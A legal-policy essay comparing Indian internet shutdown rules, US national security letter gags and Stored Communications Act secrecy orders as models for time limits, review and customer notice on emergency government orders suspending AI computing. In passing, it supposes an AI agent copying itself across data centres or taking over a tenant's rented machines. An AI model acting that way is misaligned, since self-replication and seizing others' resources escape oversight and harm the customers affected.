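The weakness of the railway rule is that the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether to continue it, and the Campbell renewals show how easily an official can keep finding that an emergency persists. A ban on renewal on the same facts would prevent that, but the agency would need another way to deal with a danger that continued. When its ten-day suspension ended, the SEC could go to court or suspend the security's registration. AI developers generally hold no comparable registration, so a compute law that copied *Sloan*'s rule would also have to let the agency ask a judge for a longer order.

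An outside reviewer could then decide whether an extension was justified. The agency would have to present its evidence before the first order expired, and the developer, and preferably affected customers, would be able to respond. If the reviewer needed a few more days, a single short extension with a fixed maximum would be safer than an automatic restart or an open-ended suspension.

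## India's internet shutdown rules

Indian governments regularly order private telecoms companies to cut off internet service in a particular area, often because of a protest or unrest. Maheshwari and Daka's *Curtains over Connectivity*, published in May 2024, reports 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, or roughly 100 a year. Since 2017, national rules have required written reasons and a review for each order. The orders go to the telecoms companies, whose customers lose service, much as a cloud company's customers would if it were ordered to suspend computing.

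### The Kashmir shutdown

On 4 August 2019 the authorities cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet across the Kashmir valley, a day before the Indian government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish her paper's Srinagar edition for more than two months. She and Ghulam Nabi Azad, an opposition politician, asked India's Supreme Court to restore communications.

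The petitioners had to sue without copies of the orders because officials had not made them available. The government first claimed a right to keep the orders secret. It then dropped that claim but produced only samples, saying there were too many orders and that officials were changing them daily. The judges eventually saw eight communications orders, four from police inspectors-general and four from the home department confirming them.

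In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), decided 159 days after the shutdown began, the Supreme Court of India held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. A suspension cannot be indefinite and must be proportionate, so the government has to consider whether something less intrusive would work. Because the 2017 rules set no maximum term, the Court told the committees that review these orders to review each one again within seven working days of the last review.

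The Court also told the authorities to publish every order so that the people affected could challenge it. The 2017 rules did not mention publication, but the judges held that people are entitled to see an order that affects their lives, liberty or property. A government could withhold part of an order only if it justified this to a court.

The government defended the shutdown by citing cross-border terrorism and the use of social media to incite violence and spread false news. It said officials could not separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens, and that an attempt in 2017 to block only some websites had failed. The Court accepted that there might still be a danger but said the state should have examined whether it could block only social media. An agency that closed a whole data centre because it could not identify the dangerous tenant would be making a similar argument, and a judge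 could ask what alternatives it had considered.

The Court did not restore service, but it told the authorities to review their orders at once, revoke any that were unlawful under its ruling, and consider allowing hospital services and limited online banking. The remedy was cautious partly because the judges had not seen all the orders and did not know which were still in force. The government therefore benefited from its own failure to produce them. A compute law could prevent this by making an order lapse unless the agency files it with a court within a day.

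### What changed between 2017 and 2024

The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* left several gaps. Its *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* replaced those rules in November 2024 and filled some of the gaps.

| Subject | 2017 rules as first issued | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue an order | The home secretary of the national or a state government | The same |
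| If the home secretary cannot act in time | An authorised senior official may act, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours | The same |
| Contents | Written reasons | Written reasons and a defined area, service and duration |
| Milder measures | Not mentioned | The official must first consider other reasonable means |
| Maximum term | None | 15 days for each order |
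| Review | Within five working days | Within five days |
| Reviewers' powers | To record findings | To record findings and set the order aside |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Required |

The 15-day maximum is probably older than the 2024 rules. A 2020 amendment to the earlier rules, mentioned in Khaitan & Co's *Government Publishes Rules for Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services* (2024), seems to have introduced it.

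The new rules adopt much of the *Bhasin* judgment but omit the repeated reviews. The Court had required those reviews only until the government filled the gap in the rules, and officials can argue that a 15-day maximum does so. That argument works only if officials don't renew the order, and the rules do not restrict renewals. In the US, by contrast, the Supreme Court stopped the SEC from issuing one order after another on the same facts. The Indian rules also set no deadline for publishing an order and no consequence for failing to do so.

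The 24-hour confirmation rule would work well for orders to suspend AI computing. An official on duty at night could stop an attack, and the order would end the next day unless someone more senior had read the reasons and agreed. In *Bhasin* the Court required the senior official to consider the order independently and take account of any change in circumstances. The deadline is realistic because an agency can have a senior official available within 24 hours much more easily than a court can promise a judgment in that time.

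### Unpublished orders

Maheshwari and Daka report that most of the state governments responsible for the 428 shutdowns still did not publish their orders, despite the instruction to do so. A parliamentary committee complained in December 2021 that neither the telecoms department nor the Home Ministry kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered. Without these records, the national government could not tell how well the states were following the rules.

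The review committees' decisions were also hard to find. In *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2024), a lawyer for the foundation told the Supreme Court of India that, four years after *Bhasin*, officials were not publishing the committees' orders. The Court agreed with the government that the committees' deliberations could stay private, but held that the government must publish the final orders. The 2024 rules, issued nine months later, require publication of the suspension order but do not mention publishing the committee's decision. This makes it very difficult to establish how often, if ever, the committees reject an order.

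Publishing a compute order in full could damage the reputation of a customer who turned out to be innocent. An agency could avoid most of that harm by sending the customer the reasons and publishing a shorter version of the order.

A cloud customer needs its own copy of the order, even if the government posts it online. People whose phones lose the internet during a protest soon find out that their neighbours have lost it too, and can guess why. A cloud customer whose machines stop may instead suspect a hardware fault or an unpaid bill, and would have no reason to check a government website.

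### Short orders and late reviews

In July 2026 protesters gathered at Jantar Mantar in central Delhi over a leaked medical entrance exam. The Home Ministry issued six orders in seven days suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of the site. The Software Freedom Law Centre, India, a legal services group, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the orders. The group complained that the orders did not explain why a blanket suspension was necessary and that officials had issued them mechanically (The Pioneer, *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC*, 2026). It also asked for the orders to be published (Thapliyal, *PIL In Delhi High Court Challenges Internet Shutdown Around Jantar Mantar*, 2026).

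The protest ended on 25 July after the education minister resigned, and service returned soon after. Two days later the group withdrew its case, so the court never ruled on whether the orders were lawful. Legion LegalTech's challenge to the June order against Anthropic ended in much the same way.

Six orders in seven days suggests that each lasted only a day or two, so a committee with five days to meet could have reviewed each order only after it ended. The racehorse trainer in *Barry v. Barchi* similarly faced a 15-day suspension that could end before it was reviewed. A compute law that encouraged short orders would need to count them together, so that the review deadline ran from the first order and renewals could not restart it.

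Governments can also get around the maximum term by issuing successive orders. The July orders together covered little more than a week, which a single order could lawfully have covered. But in 2023 the state government of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of May to December by issuing one short order after another during ethnic violence. Officials had to reconsider the shutdown each time, which is better than having an order with no end date, but people still went without the service for months.

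The Home Ministry suspended mobile internet in Delhi again for 24 hours from 10 p.m. on 9 October 2026, before another protest. The order covered a four-kilometre radius, about seven times the area of the July orders. According to IANS's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026), the government called this proportionate because the police feared disorder and the organisers planned to go ahead without permission. It also cited the police's experience on 20 July.

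The short duration and defined area make the October order easier to defend than the Kashmir shutdown. The reference to 20 July is less persuasive. The Home Ministry had issued a suspension order that day, so the episode is uncertain evidence that cutting off the internet prevents disorder.

India's Supreme Court held a special hearing on Sunday 11 October and found a preliminary case of contempt against officials. That finding concerned restrictions on trains, not the internet order, as Roy shows in *Prima facie contempt case made out over Delhi Metro restrictions during protests*. Mobile service had been due back most of a day before the hearing. The government later asked the Court to modify its order so that lawful internet suspensions could continue.

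Courts are more likely to be able to help when a shutdown lasts longer. Shortly before the *Bhasin* judgment, the Gauhati High Court allowed a petition to relax a suspension of mobile internet. SCC Online's *Suspension of internet services permissible in specific situations* (2020) reports that the court required the authorities to restore service as conditions return to normal. Courts could apply a similar test to a compute order, requiring the agency to lift it once the developer had fixed the fault.

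### Review by officials of the same government

Three senior civil servants sit on each review committee. The Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, chairs the national committee, and each state's chief secretary chairs that state's committee. The third member of a state committee cannot be the home secretary, who issues the shutdown orders.

India's system has two advantages over the American arrangements for AI. The committee must review every order even if no one complains, while under the AI Kill Switch Act the company would have to petition for a review. The committee's chair also outranks the official who normally signs the order, whereas an appeal against Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would have gone to his subordinate.

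But all the reviewers work for the government that ordered the shutdown, and a home secretary may well be carrying out a minister's decision. The rules give the people affected no right to address the committee, which has no outside experts. Such a committee could notice that an order gave no reasons or covered too large an area, but it would have struggled to settle the technical dispute over Fable 5.

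India's courts have sometimes relied on officials too. In May 2020 the Supreme Court of India (2020) considered complaints that the authorities had slowed Kashmir's mobile internet to 2G speeds, and sent the question to a special committee chaired by the national Home Secretary. Faster 4G service returned in February 2021, 18 months after the original shutdown. The case also shows that an order to slow a service needs its own time limit, even if slowing the service seems milder than stopping it.

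For orders suspending AI computing, a review committee of government officials would be most useful in the first day or two, when it could meet faster than a court and cancel a plainly faulty order. It should not replace a hearing before someone outside the government, especially if the order is likely to last more than a day or two.

### Cutting off a district and stopping one workload

An Indian internet shutdown cuts off thousands of people who are accused of nothing, and it restricts their speech as well as their work. An order to stop one tenant's workload is much narrower, so a court should more readily find it proportionate. The Indian judgments are therefore weaker support for a targeted tenant than for bystanders who lose the use of their machines because they share a building with the target.

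However, a single tenant may need an individual hearing more than a phone user does. Whether the tenant's workload is attacking a hospital depends on facts about that workload, which the tenant may be able to explain, whereas a protest's threat to public order across a district does not depend on any one phone user's conduct.

The tenant would also have fewer people to challenge the order on its behalf. The Indian orders went to telecoms companies, which need government licences to operate and have little reason to fight an order that ends in a day. The cases described above were brought by an editor, a politician and campaign groups. Campaigners can see an internet shutdown and sue over it, but they are unlikely to hear about the suspension of one cloud account. Anyone harmed by an Indian suspension order can ask a High Court to review it, and a compute law should give the tenant at least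 that right.

Suspending a popular model is closer to an internet shutdown, because it stops many people's work at once. The Indian Supreme Court's request that officials consider restoring hospital and banking services first would make sense in that case, if the developer can tell those users apart from others. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality in June, but it might more easily identify a hospital with a business account.

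A protest usually ends whatever the government does, so an internet suspension can often expire safely on a date that officials choose in advance. But a flaw in an AI model remains until someone repairs it, so a 15-day limit on a compute order might run out while the model is still dangerous.

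## Gag orders attached to national security letters

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand a customer's records from an American internet company, and it can attach a gag order without asking a judge. Unlike an Indian phone user whose internet has been shut off, the customer usually notices nothing, because the service keeps working and the gag stops the company from mentioning the demand.

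Companies have spent two decades fighting these gag orders in court. National security letters do not stop anyone's computing, but an agency that wanted to keep a cloud customer from learning why its machines had stopped would probably rely on the decisions in those cases.

### How a letter and its gag work

A national security letter is a type of subpoena that an agency issues on its own authority. Under 18 U.S.C. 2709 (*Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*), the FBI can send one to a telephone company or an "electronic communication service provider". Recipients have included a small web-hosting firm and Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites. The FBI can ask for a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, and for records of electronic communications, but not for the content of messages. The Congressional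 Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* counts five provisions that authorize these letters, and the other four mostly cover financial and credit records.

A senior FBI official must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. To add a gag, the official must also certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's physical safety, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomatic relations. The company may then tell only its lawyer, the people whose help it needs to comply, and anyone else the FBI approves, and the gag binds them too.

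No judge reviews either certificate before the letter is sent. The FBI must go to court to enforce the letter or the gag, but companies have rarely made it do so. In 2008 the NYCLU, a New York civil-liberties group, reported an official finding that about 97 per cent of recipients were under a gag. At most three recipients had challenged one by then.

### Nicholas Merrill's 11 years

In February 2004 the FBI delivered a letter to Calyx, a web-hosting firm in New York, asking for records linked to one email address. The law then imposed a permanent gag on every recipient, and its text made no exception for talking to a lawyer. Calyx's chief executive, Nicholas Merrill, could not publicly identify himself as the recipient, so he and the company sued as "John Doe", together with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

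A federal judge in New York, Victor Marrero, struck down both the letters and the gag that year. In 2005 a judge in Connecticut provisionally blocked the gag in another case. While the government was appealing both rulings, Congress amended the law. From March 2006 an official had to certify the need for each gag, and the recipient could ask a court to lift it. But if a top official certified that disclosure might endanger national security or interfere with diplomatic relations, the judge had to accept the certification as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith.

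In November 2006 the government dropped its demand for Calyx's records but kept the gag order. Frontline's *Gag Order Gone, Secrets of a National Security Letter are Revealed* (2015) reported that Merrill could not fully disclose the letter until December 2015, more than 11 years after he received it. He had been able to discuss parts of the story earlier, and appeared in a Frontline film in 2014.

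### The safeguards from film censorship

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts treat it as the most serious kind of restriction on free speech, and they presume it unconstitutional until the government justifies it.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. The Court set out three safeguards: a restraint before court review may last only for a specified brief period, the review must be prompt, and the government must be the one to go to court and prove its case.

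Under the 2006 law, a gagged company had to go to court itself to challenge the gag. The government objected that having to defend every gag in court would be a heavy burden, since hardly any recipients wanted to contest one. In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, responded with a procedure it called reciprocal notice. The FBI would tell each recipient that it could object within about 10 days. If the company objected, the government would have about 30 days to ask a court to keep the gag, and the court would have about 60 days to decide. The gag would stay in force during this process, and would continue if the company did not object.

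A company could object by sending a letter instead of filing a lawsuit, which was much easier. This also largely answered the government's complaint about the burden of going to court, because it would have to do so only when a company objected.

The judges also struck down the rule that made an official's certificate conclusive, saying it would "reduce strict scrutiny to no scrutiny". Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government would now have to give the judge, in private if necessary, a good reason to expect that disclosure would cause harm related to terrorism or foreign intelligence.

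The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision before the deadline, according to the NYCLU announcement *Obama Administration Will Not Ask Supreme Court To Take Up National Security Letter*. In *Doe v. Holder*, the district court then considered whether the gag on Merrill was still justified.

The Second Circuit cited a 1971 case about obscene pictures seized by customs officers to show that a court could add time limits to a statute. The statute in that case had no deadlines, so the Supreme Court added limits of 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 days to finish them. If Congress passed a compute law with no deadline for justifying a gag order, a court might likewise add one instead of striking the law down. A developer could not count on this, because judges add deadlines only where they think doing so fits what Congress intended.

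### What Congress adopted in 2015

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 added reciprocal notice to section 3511 of title 18 (reproduced on FindLaw) and changed some of the time limits.

| Step | Second Circuit's procedure, 2008 | USA FREEDOM Act, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| The company objects | Within about 10 days | No deadline |
| The government applies to a court | Within about 30 days | Within 30 days |
| The court rules | Within about 60 days, barring special circumstances | "Expeditiously", with no number of days |
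| The company does not object | The gag continues, and the company may sue once a year | The gag continues, and the company may seek review at any time |

The government must now also give the court specific facts showing why disclosure may cause harm. Congress did not require a judge to approve a letter before the FBI sends it, but it did let companies publish the number of letters they receive as a range, such as 0 to 499.

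Recipients lost a real protection when the 2015 Act dropped the 60-day limit. Under the 2008 procedure, a ruling would have taken at most about 100 days, while the Act guarantees only that the government will file its papers within 30 days of an objection.

### Five letters to CREDO and Cloudflare

Between 2011 and 2013 the FBI sent three national security letters to the phone company CREDO Mobile and two to Cloudflare. Both companies sued. In 2013 a federal judge in San Francisco, Susan Illston, ruled the 2006 law unconstitutional but put her ruling on hold during the government's appeal. After Congress changed the law, she upheld the new version and then examined each gag. She set aside the gags on the two letters CREDO had received in 2013 because she found the government's reasons for them insufficient.

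The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in *In re National Security Letter* (2017) that the amended law was constitutional. By then the FBI had closed two of the investigations and lifted or narrowed the gags itself. Only one of the five gags remained fully in force, about five years after Cloudflare received the letter.

The two gags that the FBI relaxed had different results for customers. Cloudflare could now reveal which account the FBI had asked about. CREDO could reveal the date of its letter and whether it had handed anything over, but nothing that might identify the customer, so it still could not notify that customer.

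The judges thought the 2015 law supplied all three *Freedman* safeguards. They considered thirty days brief enough and the burden of sending an objection trivial. The companies wanted a fixed deadline for the court's ruling, but the judges presumed that courts would act fast enough to protect free speech. Their own court, however, took more than four and a half years to decide on the companies' request for a rehearing, which was made on 2 October 2017 and refused on 11 May 2022.

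### Why courts apply *Freedman* differently

The courts disagree about how far a gag on a letter's recipient resembles film censorship. The Second Circuit called the gag "not a typical prior restraint", since an internet company is not in the business of publishing opinions and the gag covers only one narrow subject. But it still required the government to go to court. The judges noted that the company had no part in the investigation until the FBI involved it, and that it wanted to criticize the government. They also cited an inspector general's finding that the FBI had broken its own rules on using the letters.

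The Ninth Circuit's amended *In re National Security Letter* (2022) is more sympathetic to the government. The court compared the gag to grand jury secrecy, because the company learns the secret only from the government's demand. The majority did not have to decide whether *Freedman* applied, because it thought the law satisfied *Freedman* anyway. Chief Judge Murguia agreed with the result but wrote separately. She assumed the gag was a prior restraint, and she thought the comparison with other secrecy rules was unnecessary and might mislead.

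Her worry seems to have been justified. According to a summary by Willamette Law Online (2023), the same court held in 2023 that *Freedman* did not apply when Twitter wanted to publish classified information about the government's demands. EFF described the ruling as part of a trend towards "prior restraint lite".

The grand-jury comparison could partly help a compute provider challenge a gag order, because the Supreme Court has held that a state may not permanently forbid a grand-jury witness to reveal what he knew before testifying. A provider told to switch off a tenant learns of the order from the government, but it has its own logs and record of when the machines stopped. A gag on those records would be considerably harder to defend than one on the agency's reasons.

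### Two reviews by the FBI

In January 2014 President Obama directed that gags end within a fixed time unless the government showed a real need for more secrecy. The Intercept (2015) reported that officials had settled on a limit of three years or the end of the investigation, whichever came first. Congress then required formal procedures.

The FBI's *Termination Procedures for National Security Letter Nondisclosure Requirement*, dated 24 November 2015, provide for a review three years after the FBI opens a full investigation and another when it closes the case. A case that closes within three years gets only one review. Officials have 30 days to complete each review. The gag then ends unless the FBI decides that a legal ground for it still exists. This default is sensible because officials must act to keep the gag.

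The three years run from the start of the investigation, regardless of when the FBI sends the letter. If the FBI sends a letter in the fourth year of a 12-year investigation, the three-year date has already passed, so nobody has to review the gag until the investigation closes about eight years later. If the FBI keeps the gag when it closes the case, the procedures never require another review. They also don't cover investigations that had closed and passed the three-year date before the procedures took effect.

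The FBI agent on the case first recommends whether to keep or lift the gag, and a lawyer and several supervisors must approve the recommendation. They may rely on the original reasons for the gag if current facts still support them. Only a decision to lift the gag then goes through an extra check at headquarters. The procedures give companies no rights they can enforce in court.

Judges can fill some of these gaps. The Ninth Circuit noted that one court had ordered the government to justify a gag every three years. A judge in Maryland had ordered a review every 180 days until the FBI's procedures were ready. But in *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal* (2022), another challenge to gags with no end date, the Ninth Circuit held that judges need not schedule periodic reviews. Companies may ask for a review as often as they like, according to *9th Circ. Says Courts Needn't Initiate Security Letter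 Reviews* (Berg, 2022), but that does little for a customer whose company has forgotten about the letter.

The government's statistics give little help in judging how often the reviews end a gag. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, covers the letters issued in 2025 and the number of requests for information in them, but it does not appear to count gags reviewed or lifted. The five letters to CREDO and Cloudflare are a poor basis for an estimate, because those companies were unusually determined to challenge the gags.

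When the FBI lifts a gag, it notifies the company, but the procedures do not require anyone to tell the customer. An EFF report found that most recipients publish nothing once the gag is lifted. Some may tell the customer privately, which the law permits but does not require.

The FBI has also given recipients wrong information about their rights. In a letter to the FBI, the Internet Archive (2016), a digital library, pointed out that the bureau had told it it could challenge its gag only once a year, although Congress had removed that limit in 2015. The FBI admitted the mistake and said it would correct it with other recipients. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *FBI forced to clarify 'thousands' of ultra-secretive spy orders after legal blunder*, EFF said the error might have deterred "potentially tens of thousands of providers" over about 17 months. The number of separate companies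 was probably smaller, since one company can receive many letters. A right to object does little good if the official notice describes it wrongly, and a compute law could prevent this by prescribing the wording.

### What would carry over to a suspended workload

The FBI's gag orders work because the person under investigation doesn't know about the letter and carries on as before. A customer whose computing is suspended sees within minutes that its machines have stopped, and if it was using them for an attack, it will probably guess why. Keeping the order secret after that gains the government very little.

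The government may still have good reasons to hide some details. If an AI agent has copied itself to several data centres, for example, the agency may not want to reveal which copies it has found or how. The FBI's letter to CREDO is a useful precedent for disclosing some information and withholding the rest, though a compute order would need to divide it differently. The provider could tell the customer immediately that an agency had ordered the stop, the general reason and how to contest it. The agency could withhold the sensitive details for a few days, and a judge could review them in private.

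The rule that the government must go to court and justify the gag with specific facts should apply in full to suspension orders. The need for secrecy is weaker once the machines are off, and the harm to the customer is much greater than when the FBI copies records.

It would be a mistake, however, to rely on the gagged company to object. The Ninth Circuit said *Freedman* does not require court review "for the benefit of individuals who do not wish to speak". A compute provider with one small account at stake may not wish to speak, even when its customer badly wants to know what happened. Congress could let the customer object, since the customer at least knows that its machines are off, or it could require the government to defend every gag in court. The government's complaint about the burden would be weaker here, because suspensions should be far rarer than requests for records.

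Gag orders attached to emergency suspensions of AI computing would need much shorter time limits than those for national security letters. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so if Commerce had attached a gag with a 30-day filing period, the order could have ended before the government had to file anything. A review at three years would come far too late to be useful.

*Lee v. Thornton* (1976), which the Second Circuit mentioned only in passing, is a better guide to timing. In *Lee*, the same court required officials who had seized a vehicle to act on the owner's petition within 24 hours and to hold a hearing on the grounds for the seizure within 72 hours. A developer could not rely heavily on *Lee*, because the Supreme Court has since taken a narrower view of what the Constitution requires after vehicle seizures, in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024). But a legislature could still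 adopt the deadlines in *Lee*, and losing a car for three days is a fair comparison with losing a server.

These limits on gag orders would not determine how long the suspension itself could last, because *Freedman* protects speech. Lifting a gag order would not restart the customer's computing. The customer's right to a hearing about the suspension would still depend on due process cases such as *Mathews* and *Barry*, or on the compute law itself.

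The two kinds of order could also overlap. An agency might order a provider to suspend a customer's computing on the same day that the FBI uses a national security letter to request the customer's account records from that provider. The provider could lawfully explain the suspension but could not mention the letter, and a cautious legal department might disclose neither. A compute law should state that a gag on a records request does not cancel the duty to tell a customer why its computing was suspended.

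## Secrecy orders that stop cloud companies from telling customers

In most criminal investigations, prosecutors need a court order to stop a cloud company from telling a customer about a demand for the customer's data. They apply for one under 18 U.S.C. 2705(b), part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The FBI does not need a court's approval before it attaches a gag to a national security letter.

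Section 2705(b) covers only secrecy about warrants, subpoenas and court orders for customers' data. An order to switch off a customer's machines does not demand data, so an agency would need some other legal authority to keep a suspension secret. But a law on suspending computing would also involve the government, a cloud company and its customer, and Congress could learn from how section 2705(b) has worked without a time limit.

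### Five harms and no end date

The Act does not normally forbid a company from telling its customer about a demand. But a judge must order secrecy if there is reason to believe that disclosure will lead to one of five harms listed in Title 18 of the U.S. Code: danger to someone's life or physical safety, flight from prosecution, destruction of or tampering with evidence, intimidation of potential witnesses, or "otherwise seriously jeopardizing an investigation or unduly delaying a trial". The last is broad enough to cover almost any investigation that the suspect does not yet know about.

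A secrecy order under section 2705(b) lasts "for such period as the court deems appropriate". The section sets no maximum term and does not require anyone to tell the customer afterwards. Section 2705(a), which applies when the government itself must notify the customer, allows a delay of up to 90 days, with extensions of up to 90 days each. When the delay ends, the government must send the customer a copy of the demand, describe the inquiry and explain the delay.

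A federal court in Utah pointed out this difference in *In re United States for an Order* (2015). The government also does not have to notify customers when it obtains their data with a warrant, so if the provider is under an indefinite secrecy order, they may never find out.

Some judges have refused to issue orders with no end date. A Texas court held in 2008 that the First Amendment required a fixed expiry date, and a California judge declined in 2015 to silence Yahoo indefinitely. When Adobe challenged an order in 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that section 2705(b) itself does not require an end date, though it granted part of Adobe's application.

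### Microsoft's 3,250 orders

Microsoft sued the Justice Department in Seattle in April 2016 over secrecy orders. It said federal courts had issued more than 3,250 of them against it in 20 months, and that nearly two-thirds had no end date. Most of the orders concerned consumers' accounts, but some stopped Microsoft from telling a business that investigators had searched an employee's email.

The government asked the court to dismiss the case, but Robart (2017), in *Microsoft Corporation v. United States Department of Justice et al*, let the First Amendment claim go ahead. He reasoned that an indefinite order resembles a permanent injunction against speech and that the need for secrecy may fade once an investigation ends. He also let Microsoft challenge the "reason to believe" standard and the breadth of the fifth harm. At that stage he had to assume that Microsoft's allegations were true,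 so he did not decide whether the law was unconstitutional.

Robart thought the *Freedman* safeguards for official censorship probably did not apply, because a judge had imposed each order. But he held that the government would still have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A compute law that required a judge to approve every gag order would therefore still need to limit how long each order lasted.

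Microsoft also argued that its customers had a Fourth Amendment right to know when the government searched or seized their property. Robart dismissed that claim because Supreme Court and Ninth Circuit precedent barred the company from pursuing it. Courts treat Fourth Amendment rights as personal, so the person searched must generally assert them. EFF regretted this part of the ruling. It left customers unable to assert the right, because only they could bring the claim and the secrecy orders kept them from learning that they had one.

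A court might likewise refuse to let a compute provider assert its customer's rights, which is another reason to let the customer itself challenge a suspension and any gag order.

### The Justice Department's one-year limit

Microsoft dropped its lawsuit in October 2017 after the Justice Department changed its policy, so the court never issued a final ruling on the First Amendment claim. In *Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b)*, Deputy Attorney General Rosenstein (2017) told prosecutors to assess the need for secrecy in each case and to request no more than a year at a time "barring exceptional circumstances", such as some national security investigations.

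The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders* (2022) also requires a supervisor to approve any extension that takes a secrecy order's total length past 18 months, unless a target is abroad or a fugitive. A supervisor must also approve any application when the target probably already knows about the investigation. When prosecutors close a case, they must immediately review any remaining secrecy orders and end those they can no longer justify.

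Prosecutors do not have to end an order early if they believe someone used the account solely as criminal infrastructure, for example to send malicious software. If an AI agent took over a small company's rented machines, investigators might mistake the company's account for the attacker's and apply this exception, and the company could wait a year for an explanation.

*Obtaining Evidence*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, kept the one-year limit when the department updated the relevant section in September 2024. In a House debate in August 2026, Representative Jamie Raskin gave the limit as three years, so he may have been referring to a later change or a different rule. He also objected that the department could withdraw or ignore its policy at will. His objection is sound. Both memos state that they create no enforceable rights, so a customer kept uninformed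 for five years could not sue over a prosecutor's breach of the one-year limit.

### Blanket orders that leave the decision to prosecutors

On 11 December 2023, federal prosecutors in Washington asked a magistrate judge for a secrecy order before they had a particular subpoena to attach it to, and she granted it the same day. For the next year, prosecutors could attach the order to any subpoena for user records in one investigation, regardless of the user or company. Each time, they only had to decide for themselves that disclosure would cause harm.

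In January 2024 the government served X, formerly Twitter, with the secrecy order and a subpoena for two users' records. X challenged the order and lost in the district court, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in July 2025. Garcia (2025) wrote for three judges in *In re Sealed Case* that the magistrate had "outsourced to the government the very evaluation that Congress assigned to the court".

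Garcia explained why a judge could hardly make that finding a year in advance. Disclosure would no longer do harm if the investigation became public, or if the suspect was arrested or died. Prosecutors could also use the order for people with only a minor part in the case. The magistrate had covered all these possibilities in two lines.

Under the ruling, a judge may still issue one secrecy order for several existing subpoenas after considering them all. The court did not hold that orders covering future subpoenas are always unlawful, and it did not decide the First Amendment question.

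A similar problem could arise if an AI agent copied itself to rented machines in several data centres. An agency might want a single gag order covering every tenant whose machines it had to stop, including tenants it had not yet found. Some of them would be victims who did not know the agent was there. Under Garcia's reasoning, a judge would have to explain why telling each tenant, or each type of tenant, would cause harm. But Garcia relied on the wording of section 2705(b), which assigns that finding to "the court". The ruling does not stop Congress from giving the decision to an official, so a compute law would also need to assign it to a court.

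The decision could also help a company whose suspension ended before a court could review it. Prosecutors had the order against X lifted during the appeal, but the D.C. Circuit ruled anyway. It generally treats orders lasting less than two years as too short to litigate fully, which would cover almost any plausible compute suspension. A challenger must also show that it expects to face another such order, which was easy for X because it receives thousands of demands a year. A developer with a popular model might be able to show this, but a small cloud tenant suspended once probably could not.

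### Complying before the argument over secrecy

The same court had been much less sympathetic to the company two years earlier. In January 2023 Special Counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account, along with an order forbidding Twitter to tell him. Twitter wanted its objection to the secrecy order settled before it had to hand over the data. The D.C. Circuit (2023) rejected that argument and upheld a $350,000 penalty for the company's delay. The Supreme Court declined to review the case (Courthouse News, *Supreme Court snubs review of nondisclosure order in Trump Jan 6 inquiry*).

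A compute provider should expect the same treatment, which would be reasonable in an emergency because a dispute over what the provider may tell its customer is a poor reason to leave a dangerous workload running. But once the machines are off, a judge could decide the secrecy question within a day or two without increasing the danger.

### The NDO Fairness Act

Representatives Scott Fitzgerald, a Republican, and Jerry Nadler, a Democrat, want to put time limits on secrecy orders into law. The House passed their NDO (nondisclosure order) Fairness Act, H.R. 6048, on 31 August 2026. The table compares the bill, as printed in the Congressional Record's *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (2026), with current law and the Justice Department's policy.

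| Subject | Section 2705(b) | Justice Department policy | NDO Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | Any period the court thinks appropriate | Usually one year or less | 90 days, or one year in child sexual exploitation cases |
| Extensions | No rule | Equal or shorter periods, usually with a supervisor's approval past 18 months | Up to 90 days each, with a new court determination |
| Reasons | Reason to believe disclosure will cause a listed harm | An assessment specific to the case | Usually written findings that harm is likely and that no milder measure would work |
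| If circumstances change | No rule | Regular review by prosecutors | The government tells the court within 14 days |
| Notice when secrecy ends | None required | The provider is told if prosecutors end the order early | The government notifies the customer within five business days |

The bill does not limit the number of extensions, so an order could still last for years. But a judge would have to examine the reasons for it every 90 days, and the customer would eventually find out and could then ask for a copy of whatever the company had handed over. This would be a large improvement on an indefinite order that nobody has to revisit.

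Fitzgerald told the House that the bill would give the person searched "a chance to be heard". But its text gives only the provider, or someone acting for it, the right to ask a court to change or end the secrecy order. That limit is understandable while the customer knows nothing, but it would make little sense after a suspension, when the customer already knows that its machines have stopped.

Challenging a secrecy order would also pause a provider's duty to hand over the data. The pause would last 72 hours unless a judge shortened or extended it. Congress should not copy this into a compute law without changes, because a provider could then keep a dangerous workload running for three days by objecting to the secrecy order. The 90-day limit would also be much too long for a suspension.

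Support for the bill grew after members of Congress learned that Smith's team had obtained some of their phone records under secrecy orders. Fitzgerald complained that the members were not told for nearly two years. Raskin defended those orders as lawful and justified, but he supported the bill because he thought courts approved too many requests based on standard wording. Fitzgerald and Raskin disagree about Smith, so their shared support for the bill suggests that the reform has broad appeal.

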